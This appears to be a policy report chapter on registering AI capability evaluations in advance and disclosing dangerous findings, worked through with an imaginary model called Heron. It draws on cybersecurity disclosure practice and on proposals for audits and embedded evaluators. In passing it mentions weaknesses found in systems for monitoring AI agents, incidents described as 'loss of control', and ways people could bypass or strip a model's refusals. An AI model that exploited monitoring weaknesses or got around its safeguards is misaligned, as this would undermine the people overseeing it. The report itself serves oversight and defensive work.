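The decision rule is the most important line to fix in advance. In a drug trial, the company has to show that an effect exists. If a safety test worked the same way, a developer could clear any model by running a trial too small to find anything. The rule for Heron instead requires the developer to show that the model's advantage is below the threshold. With 100 people in each group and about half of them succeeding, the confidence interval extends about 14 points either side of the measured difference, so Heron passes only if its measured advantage is below about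 6 points. With five people in each group, as at Los Alamos, the interval would extend more than 50 points either side, and Heron would be treated as having reached the threshold even if the trial found no difference. A developer that wants its model to pass therefore has to fund a large enough trial.

The field for earlier work matters because a developer could try many set-ups privately and register the one in which the model does worst. The due date should suit the test. For an automated exam that takes an afternoon, 30 days might be about right and a year would be far too long. A trial with human volunteers could reasonably have six months. Including a due date matters more than its exact length, and OpenAI's 2024 announcement with Los Alamos did not include one.

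An entry also needs a definite end. A developer could close it in one of four ways:

- *Reported*: the result is public, with an explanation of any departure from the plan.
- *Abandoned*: the developer stopped the test, and says why and whether it had collected any data.
- *Superseded*: another test replaced this one, and the entry links to it.
- *Withheld*: publication would be dangerous, and a named body has the full result.

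A developer could use any of these four statuses to hide results. It might abandon a test because the early scores look bad, which is why data from US drug trials that stop after enrolling patients must still be reported. It might also mark one test after another as superseded and never finish any, so the due date should carry over to the replacement unless the register's keeper agrees to a new one. A developer should be able to mark a result as withheld only if the body that received it confirms this. If an entry passes its due date without any of the four statuses, the register should automatically list it as overdue under the company's name. A duty to publish can discourage testing, so a register would work best alongside a duty to run certain tests.

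### Existing templates

Such a form could build on existing procedures. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, provides the most complete one, a step-by-step guide that divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. At the end of the planning phase, evaluators submit the plan to a repository that timestamps it. At the end of the last phase, they add a final report that explains any deviations. The plan can be public or shared only with a review board or another trusted party.

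Two of the guide's ten authors worked at the European Commission's AI Office, which receives developers' Model Reports under the EU code, so the idea is at least familiar there. But Carro and colleagues aim the guide especially at small and medium-sized teams, and they illustrate it with five existing studies and a hypothetical one. They offer no evidence that a leading developer would follow it when a result was embarrassing.

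Vaccaro designed a template for experiments in which AI agents take the place of human subjects, for example in economic games. Researchers who use it report the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings, the rules for excluding bad answers and a history of pilot tests. To show why this detail is necessary, she simulated a study of *anchoring*, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. She ran the study in 2,430 defensible ways, varying things like the model family and the system prompt. Language models showed strong anchoring in some runs, none in others and the reverse in others still, so a researcher could have picked almost any conclusion and reported it honestly.

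Her template assumes a researcher who hopes to find an effect, but a developer testing for biological risk may hope to find nothing and put little effort into elicitation. For such tests, the pilot history should include the highest score from any pilot as well as the number of prompts tried.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that collects published results from many sources and shows what is missing from each. Across 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, and only one organisation had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. The paper's wider framework includes registration, but the system itself covers items likely to appear in published documents and leaves commitments made before a test to separate registries.

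| | PREP-Eval | Vaccaro's template | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Planning and documenting any AI evaluation | Fixing the design of experiments on AI agents | Comparing published results |
| When it applies | Before the test and again at the end | Before data collection | After publication |
| Pilot tests | Mostly after registration, with changes documented | Disclosed in the registration | Left to linked registries |
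| Who sees the plan | The public or chosen parties | The public | Not applicable |
| Treatment of changes | Explained in the final report | Disclosed and justified | Differences between reported set-ups flagged |

Heron's makers could use all three together. They could plan the test with PREP-Eval, take the fields for prompts and pilots from Vaccaro, and use Evaluation Cards to link the published score to the register entry. But none of the three sets a fixed deadline for results, and experience in medicine suggests that a deadline would not be enough without a penalty for missing it.

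### Sealing a plan with a hash

A developer can keep its plan private before the test and still prove later that it didn't change the plan, by using a *cryptographic commitment*. This relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but adding one comma to the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

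Heron's makers would write the plan, add a long random number to the end, and publish a hash of the whole text in the register on 4 May. In July they would release the plan and the random number. Anyone could then recompute the hash, and if it matched the one published in May, they would know the plan was the original.

The random number prevents others from guessing the plan. Without it, a plan written on a standard form with 10 possible models, 50 possible tests and 365 possible dates would have only 182,500 possible versions. A rival with a laptop could hash them all in about a second and see which one matched.

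A matching hash shows that the plan existed on 4 May and has not changed since. The company could still have run the test in April and written the plan to suit the result. Vaccaro asks researchers to declare that they have not started collecting data, which discourages lying but can't prevent it. Carro and colleagues suggest a neater check for plans that reviewers can see. If a reviewer asks for even a small change to the test, a company that has secretly finished it would have to run it again to make the change.

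Another solution is to register a test of a model that does not exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) did this to study how easily researchers can get a desired result out of a language model. The study began with 14 existing models. On 25 March it registered the data, 11 configurations, the rules for excluding answers and a definition of which future models would qualify. It then ran the same procedure on the six qualifying models that four companies released afterwards. Heron's makers could likewise register a test before the relevant snapshot exists, and an outsider could confirm the order of events from the training records.

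A hash also can't show that the company registered every test. It might run twenty and publish hashes for twelve. It could also publish hashes for two versions of the same plan, one that treats a score above 50% as dangerous and another that sets the line at 80%, and later reveal whichever suits it. The register can prevent this by numbering the hashes and requiring the company to open all of them, so that everyone can see when a result is missing. Someone still has to inspect the company itself to find tests that never got a hash.

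Few people have used such commitments for AI tests so far. The funding page for one tool, *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, claims that the preregistration field in Evaluation Cards was empty for all 635 benchmarks. The page's author is seeking money to build the tool, and some fields may be empty only because the system failed to find a registration. But the claim is consistent with how rarely AI researchers preregister anything.

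### Looking for tests that nobody registered

Tests use chips, produce files and occupy staff, so they leave records inside a company that someone with access can compare with the register. Suppose Heron's makers ran 3,000 evaluation jobs last quarter, and an inspector picks 60 at random. If 5% of the jobs are missing from the register, the chance that the inspector picks at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If the company has hidden only one job, the chance of picking it is 2%.

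To find one hidden test, the inspector would do better to look in likely places: expensive computing jobs, payments to outside laboratories, and tests run just before the company shelved a model. The inspector could also interview the people who worked on that model. Even this approach assumes that the job records are complete and honestly labelled.

| | Access they need to find a missing test | Who controls publication |
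|---|---|---|
| Outside auditors | Computing records, test results, minutes of decisions and staff interviews, at intervals | The auditor reaches the conclusions; the public may get a summary or a redacted version |
| Embedded evaluators | The same, continuously, with access like an employee's | Depends on the contract; the best terms give the evaluator editorial control and the company narrow redactions |
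| Whistleblowers | What they already see at work | The whistleblower decides whether to speak; after a confidential report, officials decide what becomes public |

Outside auditors would work much as they do in finance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that they use secret information, including how a company allocates its computing power, to verify its claims about safety and security. An auditor could verify a claim such as "We have reported every dangerous capability evaluation." The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, so a clean report would mean only that nothing was missing from the records the company chose to show. The auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues accept that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

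METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, one of the existing reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, lists among its evidence five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This evidence is enough to judge whether the report's argument holds up, but it is less useful for finding a test that no document mentions.

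*Embedded evaluators* work inside the company. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that outside testers usually have limited access to models, limited information and little time. Someone with a desk in the building and an account on the internal systems has more access, information and time. For METR's first such assessment, in March 2026, one person spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking some of its systems for monitoring AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR's investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack lasted six days on site. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

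Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The company could remove narrowly defined sensitive information, but not a finding just because it disliked it, and the evaluator would say whether the removals affected the conclusions. Serious concerns would go to the board or a similar body. The proposal focuses on how the company monitors its internal AI agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether models behave as their makers intend. It does not include a check of the evaluation register, but adding one would be a small task for evaluators who already had access.

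On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The terms they later agreed vary widely. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture, but people with that access could probably find an unregistered test. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question any redaction without revealing what was redacted. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that reviews Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

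Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. An evaluator who might lose other business by reporting a hidden test has a reason to look less carefully.

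OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. Six people will spend four months inside OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This restriction would complicate a completeness check, because an employee's remark is often the first clue that a test exists.

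Another of the four, Transluce, may not publish results about models that stay inside the company, which are the ones the public knows least about. thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams and choose which staff they can talk to. OpenAI describes the assessments as pilots, and they may well find problems in the areas they cover. But clean results from all four would not show whether OpenAI had reported all its tests.

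*Whistleblowers* need no new access to reveal a hidden test, because the people who ran it know it exists. California's SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, if they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with power to act. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company is breaking the law. Failing to register a test would often meet neither condition, since no law yet requires registration. If a law did, an employee could report that a test was missing from the register without having to argue that the model was dangerous.

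Employees can still lose their jobs for speaking up. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, staff who are afraid will be less help to an embedded evaluator. An evaluator's contract could reduce the problem by letting any employee answer questions about the register in private.

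Courts can also force developers to make documents public, but usually after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports that the attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Officials evidently knew of many more incidents than most of the public did.

An embedded evaluator on the same terms as METR's at Anthropic looks the most promising of these checks, because it would have both access to the records and the right to publish. Whistleblowers are still necessary, since an evaluator may not know where to look. An annual audit could test the quality of the evaluator's work.

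### Thousands of versions

A large developer may save thousands of snapshots and test many of them automatically. Running 15 tests on each of 2,000 snapshots would produce 30,000 results, and nobody would write or read a register entry for each.

One standing entry can cover all the automated tests. It would list them once, define which snapshots count and commit the company to publishing a summary, such as the number of snapshots tested, the highest score and the final version's score. Readers need more than the highest score because the best of many scores tends to overstate a model's performance, as on Chatbot Arena. Only the tests that decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, perhaps a dozen for each model, would then need separate entries.

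Carro and colleagues suggest a similar division between tests that track progress during development and tests for the finished model. Under this division, a developer could run a decisive test informally, see a bad result and call the test a progress check. The entry should therefore specify in advance how the company will choose the snapshot for the decisive test, as the 2026 study of future models specified which releases would qualify. Any result that staff cite in a decision about release or safeguards should count as decisive, whatever the company called it at the time.

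### Plans that change

Researchers find faults in their plans once they start work, and models change during a trial. A register only needs to record any resulting change to the plan. When the partners at Los Alamos replaced GPT-4o with o1, they could have explained what had happened to the original plan in a two-line amendment.

Some studies of AI models already keep such records. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) set its criteria in files before producing any data, and stored them in a system that would show later edits. It kept the original file as the reference for any experiments run before a real flaw was found. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a study of how rankings shift with the method of evaluation, logged 147 amendments, kept every negative result, and stopped and reworked four defective launches.

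Logging 147 amendments is honest, but the log is hard to read, and a developer could hide an important change in it. The dates help readers most, because a change to the scoring rule is usually harmless before anyone has seen a score, but afterwards it needs a good explanation and the result under the old rule. Developers can also plan for some changes. In Vaccaro's example, an experimenter registers in advance that harder questions will replace the easy ones if more than 90% of pilot answers are correct.

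Registration takes extra work. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a survey in which researchers said it could cause more stress and lengthen projects, though on balance they recommended it. A week's delay matters to a company that releases a model every few months. But most of the entry for Heron records decisions the testers would have to make anyway.

### Entries that reveal strategy

Competitors who see an entry for a cyber test in June can infer that a new model is probably on the way. From a series of entries, they might learn how fast the company is working and which abilities it expects the model to have. Drug companies have continued to develop drugs even though rivals can see on ClinicalTrials.gov which compound a company is testing and for which disease. But an AI model may have only a few months before a better one replaces it, so early knowledge is worth relatively more to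 rivals.

The company can keep most of the entry confidential until the entry closes, and never has to describe the training method in it. If even the subject and date are too revealing, the public could see only quarterly totals, from which a competitor would learn little. For example, the totals for one quarter might be 14 biology tests registered, 11 reported, two withheld and one overdue.

Outsiders would also learn less, because they could not tell which model the overdue test concerned or plan for a particular danger. The confidentiality should therefore expire on a fixed date, perhaps six months after registration, even if the company has shelved the model. By then the entry will have lost most of its commercial value, but a result about what the model can do may still matter to anyone who has to defend against the next model.

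## How to report a dangerous capability

A register can show that Heron, the imaginary model, reached its biology threshold, but somebody still has to decide which findings call for a report, who receives it, how soon it goes out and how much detail it contains. Many proposals for making these decisions borrow from cybersecurity, where people have long argued about how to publicise software flaws without helping criminals.

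The four decisions depend on one another. A company can tell one official about an uncertain early result within hours, but a detailed public report requires firmer evidence and more care about what it reveals.

### Which findings should trigger a report

*4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (TIME, 2024) proposes that a developer should tell the public when it first observes a "novel and major capability", as measured by the developer's own safety plan. The developer would disclose only that the model had the capability, not how the company had produced it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the proposal together, although they had disagreed about a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

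This rule relies on plans that companies have already written, so it could take effect without any agreement on definitions. But it lets each company decide what triggers a report. xAI removed specific capability thresholds from its policy before adopting the final version, and a company without thresholds would rarely have to report anything.

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) started from the definition in President Biden's 2023 order, which covered high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, such as making it much easier for non-experts to build a biological weapon. Many of the 66 experts they interviewed thought such definitions too vague. Vague wording can produce too many reports or too few, because a company may report everything to avoid a penalty, or hold back borderline findings for fear that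 the law won't protect it.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest adapting a system that US cybersecurity officials use to sort software flaws by the response each one needs, from tracking it to acting on it. An AI version would sort capabilities based on how much harm they could do and how easily someone could exploit them. The categories would need rough numbers, since one official might read "high" as ten expected deaths and another as 1,000.

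Several of the experts also warned about gradual change. Suppose each new snapshot of Heron raises novices' success at planning dangerous work by four percentage points over the previous one. A rule that requires a report after a ten-point jump between consecutive snapshots would never apply, even though six snapshots would add 24 points. The company should therefore compare every snapshot with a fixed baseline, such as novices who have the internet but no AI.

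If research speeds up enough, a model could go from harmless to dangerous between two quarterly reports. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that when AI agents do or speed up much of a company's research, the company rapidly tell its home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that the resulting capabilities create or increase.

A sensible rule would require developers to report whenever a model reaches the threshold on a decisive test or the test can't rule that out, as happened with Astra in August 2026. Developers could report smaller gains in a quarterly summary, so that officials see the trend without receiving an alert about every snapshot.

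### Who should receive it

Someone who discovers a dangerous ability may not know whom to tell. O'Brien and colleagues propose a single government office, the coordinator, that would take reports from anyone who finds such an ability and pass the serious ones to people who can act on them. For a biological finding, these might include health agencies and the companies that make DNA to order. Much of those companies' screening checks for similarity to known dangerous sequences, so they would want to know about a model that could design a harmful sequence unlike the known ones.

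O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the coordinator could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports with 15 staff and about $8 million a year. It would also take reports from outside testers and whistleblowers, so a finding could reach the government even if the company didn't report it.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sharing some, but not all, of the reported information with other developers and independent experts.

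| Information | Government | Other developers and independent experts |
|---|---|---|
| Current and planned training runs, including data and methods | Yes | No |
| Test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards and security practices | Yes | Yes |

A developer would receive other companies' safety information only if it contributed its own. It could also pay a deposit on joining and get the money back in stages as it reported in good faith. Kolt did this work at Google DeepMind, where two of his co-authors were also based. In its own policy, however, the company says only that it "aims" to share such findings with governments.

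*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in which a company pauses some of its work when a model fails its evaluations, and other developers are told about every model found to have dangerous capabilities. The practical reason to tell competitors is that they may have the same problem. If Heron can help a novice, a rival's model of similar size might too, and the rival may not have run the right test.

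The same news could also speed up rivals, because a company that learns a difficult ability is achievable may put more money into reaching it. To limit this, Ball and Kokotajlo propose disclosing only that the capability exists, and they suggest that a government institute could announce it without naming the company. In such a small industry, rivals could still guess which company it was. If only four companies could have trained the model, and two of them have announced large runs, a rival who picks one of those two probably has about a 50% chance of being right. Anonymity also prevents anyone from asking the company what safeguards it has.

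The more surprising a dangerous capability is, the more rivals gain from hearing about it. Leading developers already test whether their models can help with biological weapons, so few would be surprised to hear that a competitor's model could. If the capability were entirely new, the developer would have a stronger reason to delay the public announcement while telling the government immediately.

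The proposals disagree most about when to tell the public. O'Brien and colleagues want defenders to have as much time as possible before the news gets out. Ball and Kokotajlo want the public to know when the company first sees the capability, because otherwise only AI companies and perhaps a few senior officials would know that such a system existed. They consider this an imbalance of power incompatible with republican government, and it would exist even if defenders had all the information they needed.

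O'Brien and colleagues' own reasoning offers a way to settle this. They write that defenders can get ahead if attackers don't know about the ability or can't get access to a model that has it. If Heron is unreleased and well protected, attackers can't get access, so a bare public statement helps them little (although it may tempt somebody to steal the model). If customers already have Heron, attackers could start experimenting the same day, so a short delay makes more sense. The case for telling the public quickly is therefore strongest for unreleased models, which companies currently say the least about.

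### How soon to tell them

Kolt and colleagues leave open whether a report should be due on a set date or when a model reaches a threshold, and whether governments should receive it first. O'Brien and colleagues do not set a deadline either, but they point to rules for cyber incidents. A 2022 US law gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a serious incident, and guidelines for federal agencies allow one hour.

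The Medicare portal incident in Australia shows why it matters when a reporting deadline starts. The incident took place in June 2026, but OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. Counted from that discovery, OpenAI would have missed a 72-hour deadline, and would have met a 15-day deadline, like California's for safety incidents, only if it had learned of the access on or after 26 August.

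Even with that deadline, only better monitoring could have shortened the weeks between the incident in June and its discovery in August. But once OpenAI knew about the access, it could have briefly reported what it had found so far and when it would send more. If the government had no other source, it could not begin its own checks until September.

A dangerous test result is less urgent than an incident, because nothing has happened yet, and it is also more likely to be wrong. Suppose a company runs a quick automated test on 1,000 snapshots from many models, and 50 of the snapshots are dangerous. The test flags 90% of the dangerous snapshots and wrongly flags 10% of the others. That makes 45 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so about a third are correct. If a second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, about four in five of the snapshots that both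 tests flag will be dangerous.

First results can be wrong, which is a good reason not to announce every one to the public but a weak reason not to tell a government office. Officials can keep a doubtful finding quiet, repeat the test and drop the matter if the result doesn't hold up. They may sometimes have to do the checking themselves because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, a company might break the law by confirming a finding, for instance by making a controlled substance to test whether the model's instructions work.

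The software industry has a custom for the later, public stage. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, then publishes after a fixed period. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives this period as normally 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension. The maker needs time to patch the flaw, but might never do so without a deadline.

Developers can't patch a model's dangerous capability quite as they would a software flaw. Heron's makers can restrict access to it or train it to refuse, but another company may soon build a model that does the same thing. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, many more people have the equivalent of a virus-designing tool within 6 to 12 months. The deadline for publicly disclosing a capability should therefore depend on how soon others are likely to catch up and how long defenders need to prepare.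 It should still be a fixed date, because a company can always find a reason to wait longer.

### When defenders get a head start

Landolt and colleagues studied this race for cyberattacks. In their model, a laboratory decides when to release a new AI system, and then an attacker and a defender use AI to work on the same software flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw and write a working attack, called an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it.

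Each side attempts one step a week, and better AI makes success more likely. If a step has probability *κ* of success each week, it takes 1/*κ* weeks on average, so the average time for the whole sequence is:

*T* = 1/*κ*₁ + 1/*κ*₂ + … + 1/*κ*ₙ

Landolt and colleagues estimate that Claude Mythos Preview has a weekly probability of 0.31 of finding a flaw and 0.26 of writing an exploit. An attacker with the model therefore needs about 7 weeks (1/0.31 + 1/0.26). For a defender with the same model, the weekly probabilities are 0.31 for finding the flaw, 0.31 for writing the patch and 0.37 for testing it. Shipping the patch takes another week, so the defender needs about 10 weeks in total.

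The table repeats this arithmetic for other models. It covers a single flaw and leaves out attackers who work backwards from a published patch.

| AI available | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

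Better AI speeds up both sides, but by these estimates it has helped attackers more. The defender would usually have finished first with GPT-4o, while the attacker would with Mythos Preview. Giving the new model only to the defender puts the defender ahead again, but by only two weeks. Users then take about nine more weeks to install the patch.

In the full model, Landolt and colleagues found that early access for defenders beat both immediate public release and withholding the system from everyone in 80% to 95% of simulations, depending on which two generations of AI they compared. For Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks. That figure deserves little confidence, because GPT-5.1 supplied the probabilities by playing five imaginary security experts, and the researchers had to choose a value for the harm from delay without public data. The general result is more believable because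 it held across a wide range of estimates, but it assumes that attackers can't steal the new model or get a similar one elsewhere during the head start.

Anthropic followed roughly this order with Mythos Preview. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected partners access to the unreleased model so that they could look for flaws in their own software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reportedly used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. Defenders can't fix flaws using only a description of a model's hacking skill, so a report to them about cyber risks is much more useful if it comes with access to the model or a list of the flaws it has found.

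Anthropic published a long system card for the model without releasing the model generally, so a company can give the public a detailed report without a launch. If Anthropic had published a shorter report when internal use began in February, the public would have learned six weeks earlier that such a model existed.

If a company shelves a model like this and says nothing, attackers don't get the model, but neither do the people who could use it to repair their software. Nobody is better prepared when a competitor releases something similar.

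Biological threats are harder to respond to, because a health agency can't send out a vaccine as quickly as a browser company sends out a patch. DNA companies and governments can prepare, for example by improving screening, but this may take months or years. An early warning, even a vague one, is therefore more valuable in biology, and fewer people benefit from access to the model.

### What the report should contain

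O'Brien and colleagues propose that a report to the government include the model's name, all the dangerous capability tests and their results, current and planned safeguards, and the amount of computing power used in training. They would leave out the model's design, training data and training methods, because thieves might target them. Kolt and colleagues would give governments those details too. The shorter list is enough for a report on a single capability. An official trying to improve DNA screening doesn't need Heron's design, but the amount of computing power helps to show which other companies may soon have a similar model.

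More seriously, the details in a public report may help an attacker. This is an *information hazard*, a risk of harm from spreading true information. If Heron's makers published the questions it answered about growing a virus, along with its answers, they would be publishing part of the instructions for doing it. Even naming the step it helped with could draw attention to a method few people had considered.

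Most of what a reader needs is much safer to publish. The number of questions, the model version, the scores and the performance of human experts don't tell anyone how to make a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in its public report. Readers would still have to take some things on trust, but they wouldn't be relying only on the company.

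The STREAM standard, which draws on consultations with 23 experts, sorts the contents of a report into six groups. The examples in the table are invented and concern Heron's virology test.

| Group | Example of an adequate entry |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | "The test measures help with laboratory problems in virology. A score below 20% would count as evidence that Heron can't give expert help." |
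| Construction and marking | "200 short-answer questions. Two virologists marked each answer and agreed on 92% of them." |
| Elicitation | "Snapshot of 3 June, refusals removed, web search on." |
| Model's performance | "Average 61% over ten runs, with a range of 57% to 64%. Without web search, 48%." |
| Comparison with people | "Twelve virologists with internet access averaged 40%." |
| Interpretation | "We conclude that Heron may have reached our threshold. Two of the seven reviewers disagreed." |

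The last group also asks how long staff had to study the results before deployment and what the company expects from its models in the near future. A forecast would be particularly useful to defenders, who need to prepare for the next model as well as this one.

STREAM also asks companies to report what result would have changed their conclusion. Suppose Heron's developer calls it safe because it scored only 61%. If the company would have said the same at 75% or 90%, the score did not affect the decision, and readers should not treat it as evidence of safety. If the company says it would have added safeguards at 65%, readers can see that Heron came close and can debate whether 65% was the right threshold. The company should set that threshold before the test, as with the decision rule in a register entry.

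McCaslin and colleagues say that their standard covers the quality of reporting rather than of the evaluation, so a company could meet all these criteria with a useless test. This first version focuses on sets of questions about chemistry and biology and gives only preliminary guidance for trials with human volunteers.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, found that the interpretation was the weakest part of real reports. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), he argued that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind usually failed to explain why results that often looked strong meant that a model was safe. OpenAI's 2024 report on o1-preview, for example, made an untested argument about hands-on skill.

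Companies' conclusions about dangerous capabilities depend increasingly on judgment, as Anthropic acknowledged with Mythos Preview. That is a legitimate reason for not giving a single decisive number, but a company can still explain its judgment by listing the evidence on each side, recording who disagreed and stating what would have changed their minds.

### Scores with and without safeguards

A company may also decide that a model is dangerous but that its safeguards make it acceptable. It then has to show that the safeguards work, which takes at least two scores, one with the safeguards and one without. Bowen and colleagues (2025) argued for this in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. As McCaslin and colleagues summarise the problem, a company that reports only on the model with safeguards can make it look less dangerous than it would be if somebody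 bypassed them.

Three imaginary versions of Heron show why readers need both scores.

| Score with refusals removed | Score with safeguards on | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | The model knows little, so not much depends on the safeguards |
| 61% | 5% | The model is capable, and safety depends on the safeguards |
| 61% | 55% | The model is capable, and the safeguards barely work |

The 5% alone would not separate the first two versions, and the 61% alone would not separate the last two.

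The second score also depends on what kind of user the testers imitate. If they ask each question once and accept any refusal, they measure what a casual user would get. A determined attacker might rephrase a question a hundred times or use a trick that has worked on other models. Developers should therefore report how hard the testers tried to get past the safeguards.

The score without safeguards matters most while a model stays inside the company, because some employees may use a version that doesn't refuse, and a thief who stole the weights could train the refusals away. It also matters most for a model that anyone can download, since users could do the same and the company can't recall it. If the company shelves Heron before building its customer safeguards, the score with safeguards will never exist, so the company shouldn't delay the report to wait for it.

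### A timetable for Heron

The dates below show one possible schedule for the four decisions if Heron crossed its biology threshold during training. They are based on the earlier register entry, in which a trial with 200 novices ends on 29 July. No current law requires this schedule, but a company and a government institute could agree to it.

| Date | What happens | Government learns | Affected parties learn | Public learns |
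|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | An automated test gives an alarming score | By 13 June: the score, the snapshot and how sure the company is | Nothing | Nothing new |
| 27 June | A government institute repeats the test and confirms it | Who can use Heron and how the company protects it | In confidence, DNA companies and health agencies learn what kind of help it gives | Nothing new |
| 4 July | The institute makes a short announcement | Nothing new | That the news is now public | An unnamed developer's unreleased model has probably crossed a biology threshold |
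| 29 July | The trial with novices ends | The full results | Which defences to strengthen first | Heron's name, the verdict, its safeguards and the date of the full report |
| 12 August | Staff start to use Heron | Which staff have access and how the company monitors them | Any change in the danger | Heron is in internal use |
| 12 October | The company shelves Heron as a product | Whether staff will keep using it | Whether the warning still applies | The company will not release Heron, and the full report is still due |
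| 27 October | 90 days have passed since the verdict | Nothing new | Nothing new | The method, the available scores, what would have changed the verdict, and the institute's statement on withheld details |

Ball and Kokotajlo would probably want the public to hear in June. Waiting until 4 July delays the public announcement by about three weeks, but it avoids announcing a result that, on the earlier figures, would be wrong two times out of three. It also gives DNA companies a week to prepare before anyone else hears. The first announcement does not name the company because the finding could still be wrong. If the July trial cleared Heron, the institute would publish a correction, and the company would not have suffered for reporting early.

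The week's notice for DNA companies is the part most likely to go wrong, because the more companies receive a confidential warning, the sooner one of them will leak it. The institute should have its public statement ready by 27 June and publish it immediately if the warning leaks.

The case for waiting 90 days also depends on few other models having Heron's ability. If a competitor released a model with the same ability in September, attackers could use that one, and further delay would mainly protect the company from embarrassment. The company should then publish the full report at once, except for anything that would help someone make a weapon.
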